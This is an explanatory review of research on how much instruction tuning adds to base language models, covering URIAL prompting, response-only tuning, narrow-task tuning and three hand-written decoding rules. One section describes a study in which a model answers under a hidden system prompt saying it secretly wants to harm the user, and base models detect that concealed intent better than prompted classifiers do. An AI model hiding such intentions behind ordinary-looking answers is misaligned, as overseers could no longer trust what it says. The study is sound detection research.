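Base models prompted with URIAL trailed their tuned versions most on follow-up questions. Zhao and colleagues suspected the cause was that URIAL's examples all end after one exchange, so they added a second question and answer to each. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

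Longer prompts improved scores only slightly further. Zhao and colleagues added examples from SkillMix, a dataset of high-quality requests and responses, using up to 50 with Mistral-7B-v0.2 and 250 with Llama-3.1-8B. First-request scores rose until the prompt held between 10 and 30 examples and then levelled off. Follow-up scores fell, eventually below those of the base model with no examples. Choosing the examples carefully worked better. The best of 100 candidates for a fourth example raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more examples raised it to 7.81. But the researchers chose these examples by their effect on MT-Bench, and the gains on AlpacaEval were less consistent.

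They also fine-tuned the two base models on the same kind of examples, which is a fairer comparison for prompting than a developer's finished model. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting and fine-tuning gave almost the same first-request score with 3 to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompt.

Fine-tuning worked clearly better than prompting on follow-ups, although the training examples contained none. A prompt of single exchanges seems to give the model a pattern to imitate, whereas even light fine-tuning on the same exchanges produces behavior that carries over to longer conversations. Both results suggest that a model needs little teaching to answer requests, but prompting brings out a narrower version of this ability.

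### What the examples contribute

URIAL's results also depended on how the program chose tokens. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) with a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. When Zhao and colleagues used these settings and gave Mistral-7B-v0.2 no examples, it scored 6.61 on first requests, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse at higher temperatures, while the tuned version scored about the same under every setting.

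Some failures of base models under a plain prompt therefore come from sampling. A base model may rank the start of a good answer first but leave enough probability on other continuations that a random draw picks one of them instead. Greedy decoding avoids this. Tuning makes good answers likely enough that random sampling usually produces them.

A grade of 6.61 is compatible with the win rates below 5% that Hewitt and colleagues found for other base models, because a model's answers can earn middling grades and still lose nearly every comparison. Even with URIAL, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B won only 7 to 8% of AlpacaEval comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo.

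Zhao and colleagues then altered the examples, much as Min and colleagues had done for classification. The first-request scores were:

| Contents of the three examples | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Requests only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Responses only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each response moved to another request | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Responses to unrelated kinds of request | 4.13 | 3.73 |
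| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Prompts whose examples contained only responses, without the requests, worked almost as well as prompts with correct request-response pairs. Response-only prompts don't show how a response depends on a request, so the models must have learned that elsewhere. The examples appear to supply mainly the form of a good response.

Mismatching the pairs, however, did lower scores. With six examples, moving each response to another request cut Llama-3.1-8B's score to 2.13, close to the minimum of 1, whereas random labels had barely affected classification. The model probably picks up from the examples that responses ignore their requests, and continues the pattern. If so, it represents whether a response answers its request, which is more than matching a familiar format.

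Neither experiment can show how the models acquired this ability. Instruction data in their pretraining text is one possible source, and would also help explain the high score without examples.

### Whether tuning adds abilities

If tuning mainly makes existing abilities easier to use, a tuned model should succeed at the tasks its base model can do with examples and fail at the others. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested this by instruction-tuning 90 models, starting from Llama-2 and Mistral base models. They tuned on 37 public tasks, including inference and summarisation, phrased as instructions. They prompted the tuned models with only an instruction and the base models with correct worked examples.

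The two kinds of model scored high on mostly the same tasks, and the rank correlation between their scores was statistically significant. Both also did worse when the researchers translated the prompts into Scottish Gaelic or replaced informative labels such as "Premise" with "Input 1".

A correlation alone is weak evidence, since some tasks are easier for any model. The results on BIG-bench, a collection of tasks unlike the tuning data, are stronger evidence. The tuned models solved no BIG-bench task that the base models couldn't solve from examples.

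In another variation, Bigoulaeva and colleagues tuned some models to write worked examples of a task before answering, then passed those examples to the base model. They conclude from the results that tuning lets a model apply its understanding of instructions to new tasks. In effect, the tuned model infers from the instruction what the base model would need examples to infer.

They also argue that pretraining data limits what tuned models can solve. Their experiments support this only for light tuning of fairly small models on ordinary language tasks, and provide little evidence about models that developers now train at length with reinforcement learning.

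Chen and colleagues measured how much of a developer's tuning is shallow. They kept every layer of the Llama-2 base models fixed except the last, which turns the final vector into token scores, and trained that layer to imitate the chat version. A change there can alter which words the model picks but not what the earlier layers compute. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the shares of correct answers were:

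| Model | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Base with URIAL | 4.9% | 17.7% |
| Base tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Base with new output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 32.4% |

The new output layer recovered on average 58% of the chat version's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain on questions that test truthfulness. It removed all unsafe and toxic answers. Much of the gain in arithmetic came from writing out the steps, but the altered base model still got the bakery bill wrong, giving a total of $894. The remaining gap suggests that the chat version had learned something about calculation, though that could be mathematical skill rather than instruction following.

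In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (January 2026), Munjal, Christophe and colleagues compared eight base models with their tuned versions on GSM8K, and the results seem to reverse the usual ranking. Without worked examples, the base version of Llama-3-70B solved 90.8% of the problems and the tuned version 58.2%. For Kimi-K2, which has a trillion weights, the figures were 98.9% and 67.6%. With eight worked examples in the prompt, both gaps shrank to 4 points or less.

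These figures don't show that base models reason better, because the base and tuned models were tested differently. Each model had 20 attempts at a problem and got credit if any was right. The program varied the base models' attempts by starting each with a different one of the 20 most likely first tokens, but it sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, which makes the attempts nearly identical. The tuned models also had to give their reasoning and answer in a strict data format, while a second model picked the answer out of whatever the base models wrote. Munjal and colleagues leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

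The result does show that for most of these problems, at least one of 20 openings led the base model to the right answer without any examples. That supports the idea that the skill is latent, but someone using the model wouldn't know which opening to choose. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), which also used GSM8K, excluded base models because in early trials their output was often repetitive or didn't follow the instructions.

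The second half of the study, on medical calculations, is less reliable. Its table gives the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama-3-3B identical scores in six of seven categories, which looks like a copying error.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the superficial alignment hypothesis in a more controlled way, using models from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before mid-training could add instruction data. With an empty prompt, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, which is about the length of a short paragraph and too short to teach arithmetic, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%.

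Critics of the hypothesis point out that scores often keep rising with more fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a very high score may require more information, so anyone who claims that adaptation is superficial has to specify which score they mean.

On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, the models needed just over 10 million bits (about 1.25 megabytes) to reach their best results, far more than a prompt like URIAL contains. For SmolLM3, none of the tested adaptations of the pretrained model scored above 49.6%, while the post-trained version scored 70.5%. But post-training had included IFEval's training data, so part of that difference may come from practice on the same kinds of instruction.

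## Tuning on answers without the questions

Zhao and colleagues found that example responses in a prompt work almost as well without their requests. Response tuning applies the same idea to fine-tuning. The developer keeps the responses from an instruction dataset and deletes the instructions. With k examples, the two methods minimise these quantities:

- Instruction tuning: (1/k) Σ −log p(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ)
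- Response tuning: (1/k) Σ −log p(responseᵢ | empty string)

Every training example keeps the markers for the user's and assistant's turns but leaves the user's turn empty. The user's turn contains text only when the model is tested.

Instruction tuning can teach a model to treat the user's text as a request instead of a pattern to continue, and to give a response that suits the request. Response tuning can directly teach only what good responses look like in general. The training set may contain a recipe and a cover letter, but it doesn't show which request calls for which response.

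Bayes' rule separates the two kinds of information:

p(response | instruction) = p(response) × p(instruction | response) / p(instruction).

Response tuning trains the first factor, p(response). The second factor, p(instruction | response), links the two texts, and the training data contains no instruction-response pairs from which to learn it. If the tuned model still gives fitting answers, it must have learned the link during pretraining, its only earlier training. A network doesn't store these factors separately, so the formula describes where the information comes from rather than what happens in the weights.

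Response tuning could also have weakened the link between requests and answers. Training a model to answer an empty request doesn't teach it to use requests, and might teach it to produce answers at random. Hewitt expected a "nonsense model" and ran the experiment only to confirm that removing the instructions wouldn't work.

### Results for Llama-2 and OLMo

Hewitt and colleagues used the 1,030 examples in the LIMA dataset. They tuned one copy of each base model on the full pairs and another on the responses alone, adjusting all the weights, and repeated the training five times. A judge then compared the models' answers to AlpacaEval's instructions. The average win rates against the instruction-tuned copy, corrected for length, were:

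| Model | Base model | Response-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 4.7% | 43.7% |

Both rates are below 50%, so including the instructions helps somewhat, but training on answers alone produced most of the improvement over the base model. A model that gave polished answers unrelated to the questions asked would presumably have lost nearly every comparison.

Instructions influenced the tuning only through the number of passes over the data, which Hewitt and colleagues chose from five options between 5 and 20 by testing the models on 56 separate instructions. This choice carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information, far too little to teach a model how responses correspond to instructions.

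The markers contain the words "user" and "assistant", which might have supplied some of the missing information. A base model may have learned from dialogue in its training data how an assistant treats a user. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the Llama-2 experiment with the letters A and B in place of these words. The response-tuned model still won 41.8% of comparisons, so the words help slightly at most.

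Some responses also restate their instructions. One LIMA answer, for example, begins by introducing common concerns about planting trees for carbon offsets. A model could learn from such examples to turn a restated question into an answer, and at test time it would only need to restate the user's question. GPT-4 found 99 responses that began with a restatement and rewrote them without it. OLMo-7B tuned on only the edited responses won 43.3% of comparisons with a version tuned on the same responses paired with their instructions.

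The results of this control varied more between training runs than those of the main experiment, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points compared with 1.7. The control could therefore have missed an effect of a few points, but restated questions can't explain most of the rise from 4.7%. The rewriting also left in place clues to the question that appear later in an answer, such as a list of reasons for being vegetarian.

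### Newer models and human raters

An, Kim and Kim tested response tuning more broadly in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, released in October 2024 and published at a conference in November 2025. They tuned four base models on only the responses from three instruction datasets and compared them with versions tuned on the full instruction-response pairs.

People also rated the answers, because a judge model can favor an answer for its style, and response tuning trains style most directly. The raters found about 94 to 99% of the untuned models' answers unacceptable. After response tuning, the models could answer a wide range of requests, much like the instruction-tuned models.

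A response can get a good overall rating and still miss details of the instruction. InFoBench splits each instruction into separate requirements and measures the share that the response meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 36% of the requirements untuned, 69% after response tuning and 77% after instruction tuning. Response tuning brings most of the improvement, but someone who needs every requirement met would notice the remaining gap. Only instruction-response pairs can show a model that a stated constraint changes what counts as a good response.

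The results on refusals are harder to explain by style. An, Kim and Kim added refusals to the responses but left out the unsafe requests that had prompted them. A model that had learned only how often to refuse would refuse safe and unsafe requests equally often. The tuned models instead learned to recognise and reject unsafe requests, though some did so better than others. Refusals that name the harm may give a model some clues, but it still has to connect them to a request it has never seen paired with a refusal.

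An, Kim and Kim also removed the requests from URIAL's examples and found that base models could still answer when shown only the responses. Zhao and colleagues' scores for response-only prompts agree with this. Neither experiment changes the model's weights, so the success of response tuning can't be due only to some accident of further training.

### How a model can know the answer and not give it

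Base models usually rank an instruction's own response above one written for a random other instruction. Hewitt and colleagues call this the response ranking capability. Llama-2-7B did this in 80.4% of cases before instruction tuning and 77.4% after, so by this measure tuning did not improve the capability. Base models can still fail to respond to an instruction, because they may rank some other kind of text above both responses.

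An invented example shows how response tuning could then work. Suppose someone asks a base model how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, and consider three of the texts it might produce. The last column shows what happens if tuning makes every answer 100 times more likely and every new question 100 times less likely, whatever the request was. (The new figures are relative weights, before rescaling them so that all possible texts add up to one.)

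| Possible continuation | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "Freeze the wax, then scrape it off." | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| "Soak the beans overnight." | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

Before tuning, the right answer is 200 times as likely as the advice about beans, so the model already has the ranking capability. But another household question is 15 times as likely as the right answer, so the model generates a question instead. After tuning, the right answer is the most likely of the three. It is still exactly 200 times as likely as the advice about beans, because tuning changed the probabilities of both answers by the same factor, so the preference between them came entirely from the base model.

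Real tuning changes probabilities token by token and by different amounts. Hewitt and colleagues also built an adapter from three hand-written rules, which shows that simple changes to the probabilities can be enough to bring out answers.

A model can succeed on the ranking test by matching topics, and the test is also sensitive to length. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer responses tend to score lower, and a short wrong response can outscore a long right one. Some failures in the remaining 20% may therefore have little to do with the instruction.

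### Identifying the instruction behind an answer

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, October 2026) avoids both problems by keeping the answer fixed and changing the text before it. The paper takes answers that a post-trained model wrote under hidden system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation, and tests whether a base model's probabilities can identify the prompt.

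The post-trained version of Olmo 3 7B answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. In one condition, the system prompt told the model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to, and that it should be helpful and honest. Other conditions used a prompt about a secret wish for friendship, a prompt about a love of owls, or no special prompt. Amram removed answers that contained telltale words, such as "harm" or "secret", and answers that a judge model flagged as harmful or unlike an ordinary assistant's.

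The base version of Olmo then scored each remaining answer x to a question q twice, following two different descriptions of the assistant, A and B:

Λ(x) = log p(x | A, q) − log p(x | B, q).

A positive value favours description A. Both terms contain the same answer, so a long answer has no built-in disadvantage. All the answers also concern the same questions, so an answer's topic can't reveal the prompt.

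A single answer is weak evidence. For example, one answer written under the harmful prompt, about a group member who did little work, had a value of 0.7 when Amram compared the descriptions of secret harm and secret friendship, which means it was about twice as likely under the description of secret harm. He added up the values for 30 answers and used AUC to measure how well the totals separated the two sources. AUC is the chance that a random set of answers from source A gets a higher total than a random set from source B, so guessing gives 0.5.

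The base model scored 0.94 at telling answers written under the secret-harm prompt from answers written with no special prompt. Post-trained models did far worse when Amram showed them the candidate prompts and asked which had produced an answer. Olmo's post-trained version scored 0.36 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.48. Given 30 answers and six candidate prompts, the base model picked the right prompt 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

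The base version of Qwen2.5, which comes from a different developer than Olmo, also separated Olmo's harmful-prompt answers from its ordinary ones, with an AUC of 0.82. Qwen's post-trained version scored only 0.61 on the same answers, although Amram gave it the exact system prompts. He suspects that base models from different developers resemble each other because they learn from similar text, and that post-training makes them diverge. If so, the link between the prompts and the wording of the answers probably comes from the text the base models learned from.

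Amram checked whether any pair of descriptions would separate the answers. Descriptions of animal lovers did little better than chance at separating answers given under the secret-harm prompt from those given without a special prompt. But a general description of an assistant with a hidden intention perfectly separated owl-loving answers from ordinary ones, although the owl prompt contained no hidden intention. So the base model is partly detecting that there was some special prompt, whatever it asked for.

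Compared with the ranking test, this is better evidence that base models represent more about an instruction than its topic. But the system prompts mostly describe a character, and the signal becomes clear only after adding up many answers. A model that needs 30 answers to identify a prompt may be unable to write an answer that follows it.

The comparison of six prompts also had to leave out a description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model gave it the highest probability for any text written by a post-trained model, whatever prompt that model had been given. Base models therefore seem to have already learned what an assistant's answers look like, and response tuning may select this style more than teach it. This fits the theory Amram set out to test, that post-training selects and refines a character the model learned to imitate in pretraining.

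### What else the responses could teach

Deleting the instructions removes the pairs, but the responses may still teach more than how an answer should look. One way to find out what matters in them is to tune on text that answers nobody's question. Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, cut 80,000 web articles in two at random points. They fine-tuned base models to produce the second part from the first, using either the original ending or one that a chatbot had written. The data contained no explicit instructions. The average scores on MT-Bench were:

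| Training text | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Original endings | 3.82 | 3.57 |
| Endings by GPT-4 Turbo | 5.12 | 7.29 |
| Developer's tuned version | 6.27 | 6.84 |

Further training on ordinary web text did not improve instruction following, so the text must need some other property to be useful. Endings written by chatbots had that property, even though they only continued articles. GPT-4 judged the results and may favour the style of its own model family, but Xie and colleagues also tuned Mistral on 10,000 endings by Claude 3 Haiku, a model from another company. Mistral then scored 6.87, compared with 5.67 after tuning on Alpaca's 52,000 instruction pairs.

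Chatbot text could be useful for its style, or because it carries traces of the chatbot's own training in following instructions. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) is closer to the second explanation. It assumes that models acquire knowledge in pretraining and learn to follow instructions in post-training, and it tries to separate the two in the text they write. When a tuned model generates a response, the method favours tokens that are more probable under the tuned model than under its base model. Other models learned better from these responses than from existing public instruction datasets.

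The paper describes this as moving a "chat vector", the difference between the weights of a tuned model and its base model, into text. If a chatbot's responses can carry that difference, a model trained on them may learn some instruction following. But the method is for building instruction-tuning datasets, so it doesn't show that a model could learn this from the responses alone.

This objection is weak against Hewitt and colleagues' experiment. People wrote most of LIMA's responses, many of them on sites such as Stack Exchange, so those responses can't contain traces of a chatbot's training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for a link learned in pretraining than response tuning on a chatbot's output would be.

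Tuning can also raise scores by teaching a model which outputs a task permits. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned models on simplified task definitions. For classification they kept only the list of possible answers, and for tasks that require writing they removed the definition entirely. These models scored almost as well as those tuned on full definitions. Even with simplified definitions or misleading examples, tuning could raise the overlap with reference answers (ROUGE-L) from 22 to 46. Kung and Peng conclude that such gains may come from superficial patterns rather than from using the instructions as people do.

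A list of permitted labels gives a model much of what it needs for a classification task, but it is much less useful for AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, where the output could be almost anything. A response-tuned model that had learned only the form of an answer would still have to get the content from the request.

A response-tuned model could get some of the content of its answers simply by staying on topic. A language model given text about candle wax tends to keep writing about candle wax. If response tuning makes it write in the form of an answer, it will often produce an answer about candle wax, which may be what the user wanted. In that case, the link between instructions and responses learned in pretraining would be little more than this tendency.

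Staying on topic probably explains many of the easier successes. It explains the selective refusals less convincingly, because a refusal doesn't continue its topic the way an answer does. The InFoBench scores are harder to interpret, since a sensible answer on the right subject may meet many of the listed requirements even if those requirements didn't affect the model's output.

LIMA's responses also cover many kinds of text. A model tuned on them may have learned to write advice, stories and explanations during tuning, and then needed only to pick the kind that suited the request. Hewitt and colleagues could rule this out only by tuning a model on a single kind of text, such as poems, and then asking it for another kind.

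## Tuning on one narrow task, and three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues also tuned their two base models on one kind of text at a time. If tuning worked only with varied responses, a model tuned on poems should answer every request with a poem, or else write nonsense. The rest of the procedure matched their instruction tuning, and the opponent was again the LIMA-tuned version of the same base model. The length-corrected win rates, averaged over five training runs, were:

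| Training data | Input and output | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python (374 examples) | A short request and the code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics (1,000) | A word problem and its worked solution | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems (571) | "Write a poem called" with a title, and the poem | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes (1,000) | "Recipe for" with a dish, and the recipe | 14.6% | 21.5% |
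| Chess (1,000) | Two players' ratings and the moves of a game | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models gave general answers to general instructions, except after training on chess. When asked how US states got their names, the Python-tuned model listed states and explained their names in English. The recipe-tuned model began with a hyphen, as all its training recipes did, and then gave a fairly coherent answer.

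These answers were often poor. The mathematics-tuned model wrongly traced Kentucky's name to a Colonel James Kent. The win rates are also well below the 43% that the same base models reached after response tuning on LIMA. Varied training responses therefore seem to improve the answers a good deal, but a model can learn to answer without that variety.

Unlike the data for response tuning, the narrow datasets include instructions. For example, a poem follows "Write a poem called". The model can learn from one kind of request that the user's turn calls for a reply, and the experiment shows that this carries over to requests for biographies and advice. The experiment doesn't show that poems alone, without their titles, would have the same effect.

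### Why chess was different

The chess-tuned models scored about as badly as the untuned models, but for a different reason. They answered almost every instruction with a chess game, which is what they had been trained to produce.

Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the cause is that chess openings are very predictable, or low in entropy. Most games begin with one of a few moves, so the first tokens of the right output are nearly the same for every training input, and the model can predict them well by making them likely after any request. Once the model has written "1. e4", the most natural continuation is the rest of a game. Poems begin in many different ways, so training on them favours no single opening.

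They did not test this guess, and it doesn't fully explain the recipe results. Every recipe also began with the same character, a hyphen, yet the recipe-tuned models went on to answer the question. The hyphen may have constrained them less because it can start a list of anything, while a chess move can start little except a chess game.

Another possible cause is the input. It is a pair of ratings, not a request, and it reveals little about which moves will follow, so using it barely improves a model's predictions. Training on chess could therefore teach a model to ignore the user's turn. Training on requests for particular openings, each paired with a matching game, would help to separate the two explanations.

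### When the trained style returns

Hewitt and colleagues then examined when a model tuned on school mathematics writes in the style of its training data. They gave it the instructions from LIMA and compared texts using an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that similar texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. For each instruction, they measured its similarity to the mathematics problems in the training set. For the model's response, they computed

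similarity to the mathematics solutions − similarity to LIMA's responses.

A high value means that the response looks more like a training solution than like a general answer.

On instructions very similar to the training problems, the model kept the training style, including its unusual notation for calculations. It answered most others normally, except that it added a final line with four hash signs and a whole number, which is how the training solutions mark the result. It did this even when the answer had nothing to do with numbers.

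Any competent model would show part of this pattern, because a mathematical question needs a mathematical answer. The notation is better evidence, since the topic alone would not produce it. Hewitt and colleagues judged the pattern from a plot and from reading examples, and gave no statistic for its strength.

They conclude that a developer who tunes a model for one task should test it as thoroughly as a general-purpose chatbot. By contrast, the designers of Jatmo, a defence against embedded instructions, expected that a base model tuned on a single task would not carry out other commands.

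### Narrow tuning of newer models

In newer base models, narrow tuning can also reduce instruction following. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. In two versions, they used supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions by a larger model, written with or without its long "thinking" mode. In a third they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and training rewards correct final answers. They tested the results on competition mathematics (MATH500) and on IFEval's checkable instructions:

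| Version of Qwen3-14B | MATH500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.4 | 69.2 |
| Supervised, with thinking | 85.0 | 42.3 |
| Supervised, without thinking | 77.2 | 41.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.8 | 70.0 |

This is consistent with the results for Llama-2 and OLMo, because the models started from such different levels. Llama-2-7B almost never won a comparison before tuning, so its win rate could hardly fall. Qwen3-14B-Base already did well on IFEval, which left little latent instruction following for tuning to bring out. The tests also differ, and on IFEval a habit learned from mathematics solutions, such as writing out long reasoning, could push an otherwise good answer over a word limit.

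The training method mattered more than the subject. All three versions learned from mathematics problems, but only the supervised ones scored lower on IFEval afterward. Huan and colleagues also found that supervised tuning changed the model's next-token probabilities much more than reinforcement learning did, both on mathematics and on other tasks. Training on a narrow dataset may leave instruction following intact if it changes the model's behavior on other tasks only slightly.

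Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, looked for a common effect across datasets. They tuned ten base models on one dataset at a time, each with 1,000 examples of code, mathematics, general requests or older language tasks. For three of the models, they saved a copy after each of ten passes through the data. They recorded the probability each copy assigned to the text of 1,950 benchmark items, then mapped the copies so that those with similar probabilities lie close together. The copies moved towards the same area of the map whatever the dataset, and they call this area an "instruction-following" region.

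This fits the idea that many kinds of tuning bring out the same behaviour. But all the training examples used the same question-and-answer template, and learning it could also make the copies more alike. The map does not show that models in this area follow instructions better. Tuning on FLAN, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions, lowered scores on most benchmarks, so phrasing tasks as instructions isn't enough to make good tuning data.

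### Three rules in place of training

If tuning on poems, Python or arithmetic brings out instruction following, the change they have in common may be simple. The earlier finding that Llama-2 and its chat version agree on 77.7% of tokens doesn't show that it is. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but finding and correcting the other 5% could be very hard.

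They therefore wrote the changes by hand. At each step, their adapter multiplies the base model's probability for each token w, given the text so far x, by the probability from a second "model" made of rules:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of these products over all tokens, so that the results add up to one. A token needs a reasonable probability under both models to come out on top.

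The rules give each token a score r, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_rules(w | x) = e^r(w, x) / Σ e^r(v, x), summed over all tokens v.

The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when the program divides by Z(x). In effect, each rule multiplies a token's base probability by e^r before rescaling. There are three rules:

1. **End the response.** The token that ends the text gets a score of 15 × (length of the response so far) / 250. After 50 tokens this makes ending about 20 times as likely relative to other tokens, and after 100 tokens about 400 times.
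2. **Change 15 tokens by fixed amounts.** Eight tokens get negative scores. They include "I" (−5), "We" (−3) and "should" (−6), which the base model often used in needless refusals, and symbols from the turn markers (−4). Seven others, such as list marks, line breaks and the exclamation mark, get +1.
3. **Avoid repetition.** Every token that has already appeared in the response gets −1.5, which makes it about 4.5 times less likely. The published code applies this penalty to the words of the instruction as well, which discourages the model from repeating the request.

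None of the rules contains information about which answer suits which request. Only the penalty on the instruction's words depends on the request, and it makes the response less likely to reuse those words.

Suppose someone requests advice on removing candle wax from a tablecloth, and the model has only three possible first tokens. "I" and "We" would begin excuses, while "Freeze" would begin the right answer. No response exists yet, so only the second rule matters:

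| Token | Base probability | Score r | Multiplier e^r | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.70 | −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0047 | 0.022 |
| "We" | 0.10 | −3 | 0.0498 | 0.0050 | 0.024 |
| "Freeze" | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.2000 | 0.954 |

The products add up to 0.2097, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. Greedy decoding would have chosen "I" without the rules, but chooses "Freeze" with them. The rules do not favour "Freeze" over any other ordinary word. If the base model had given "Soak" a probability of 0.25, the response would have begun with "Soak".

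### What the rules achieved

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, about the same as after tuning on mathematics or poems. Hewitt and colleagues also removed one rule at a time:

| Rules in use | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| All three | 24.4% |
| Without the ending rule | 10.4% |
| Without the repetition penalty | 14.3% |
| Without the fixed changes to 15 tokens | 16.3% |

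The ending rule mattered most, so some of the base model's losses must come from failing to stop. A judge will mark down a decent answer that runs on into unrelated text. The ending rule and the repetition penalty gave 16.3% even without the fixed token changes, although neither rule has any obvious connection to instructions.

The outputs are less impressive than the win rate. Hewitt and colleagues print three examples, which they did not select for quality, and consider only one of them, an explanation of kickball, a really good answer. When asked about the names of US states, the adapted model instead described the country's location, size and early settlers. Some of the wins may come from responses like this, which are clean and relevant but don't do what the instruction asks.

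The rules also contain too little information for their designers to have supplied the missing skill through them. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the rules and their weights by trial on 56 validation instructions, so the rules do contain some information about how Llama-2 tends to fail. But choosing 15 tokens from Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 184 bits, and the few distinct weights add little. That isn't nearly enough to encode how to explain kickball, or which of many requests calls for an explanation of it. The win rate was measured on AlpacaEval's separate instructions, so the rules were not fitted to the test.

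A more serious limit is that Hewitt and colleagues report the adapter only for Llama-2-7B, which may have seen instruction data in pretraining. The narrow tuning results, however, also hold for OLMo-7B.

### How small a change is enough

Other small changes improve answers much more than the three rules do. In *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), a large base model writes until it is unsure, meaning that the probability of its top token falls below a threshold. A small tuned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. The tuned model contributes only about 10% of the tokens.

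On 11 sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, the base version of Gemma-2-27B averaged 12.4% and the small tuned model 55.7%. Together they averaged 70.3%, close to the 74.4% of the tuned version of Gemma-2-27B. The two models solved 6.7% and 4.7% of puzzles about joining the last letters of several words when used alone, but 86.0% together.

This partly answers the worry about finding the right tokens to change. In their analysis, the base model gave its top token a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the places where tuning made a substantial difference. The base model's uncertainty is therefore a fairly good guide to where to intervene. But the replacement words come from a model that has learned to follow instructions and is given the request. The three rules are better evidence that the base model can connect a request to a response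 by itself, even though they produce worse answers.

The second of those rules adds the same numbers to the token scores whatever the input. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, tried a similar change inside the network. They froze all the weights and trained one vector b for each layer, which the program adds to the layer's output h at every token:

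h → h + b.

Since b is the same for every input, any difference between the answers to two inputs must come from the base model's computation. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, including classification and science questions, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA trains small matrices alongside the frozen weights, and its adjustment can vary with the input. It reached 74.5%. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the vectors contained about 40,000 numbers and the LoRA matrices contained 9.2 million.

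Fifteen of the 18 models were already instruction-tuned, but the other three behaved similarly. When Gröger and colleagues replaced what LoRA adds with its average over all inputs, those three kept 85% of the improvement, compared with 87% for the instruction-tuned models. Keeping only the part that varies with the input still preserved 61% of the improvement on these tasks across all the models, so the average is not the only part that helps.

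A small change also doesn't prove that the skill was already there. The constant vectors learned arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher, as well as LoRA did, and no model could have learned those rules in pretraining. Gröger and colleagues interpret this as the adapter storing the key while the base model provides the ability to use one. So it matters less that Hewitt and colleagues' adapter is small than that its rules contain nothing about how to answer particular requests.

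The constant vectors also failed on some tasks when the base model had too little pretraining. In an OLMo-2-7B checkpoint with only 9 billion tokens of pretraining, they raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science questions, however, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining reached 105 billion tokens.

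## Instruction data inside the pretraining corpus

Three hand-written rules were enough to make Llama-2-7B give passable answers, but the model may have been trained on instruction data before its release. If a base model has already been trained on such data, an intervention that brings out answers may only show the effect of that training. This is a serious objection to the idea that ordinary text teaches a model to follow instructions, and it applies to many base models released since late 2023.

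### How instructions get into the data

The oldest source of instruction data in pretraining corpora is text that people wrote for each other. Web crawls collect forums, how-to pages and lists of frequently asked questions, where a request appears directly above its answer. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang et al., 2025) lists Stack Exchange, the source of many of LIMA's examples, among the usual sources of question-and-answer data. It also describes programs that extract question-answer pairs from web pages and use a language model to clean them up. The raw pages do little to weaken the case that instruction following is latent in pretrained models, because they are ordinary text. The extracted pairs weaken it more, because a developer has selected them and raised their share of the data.

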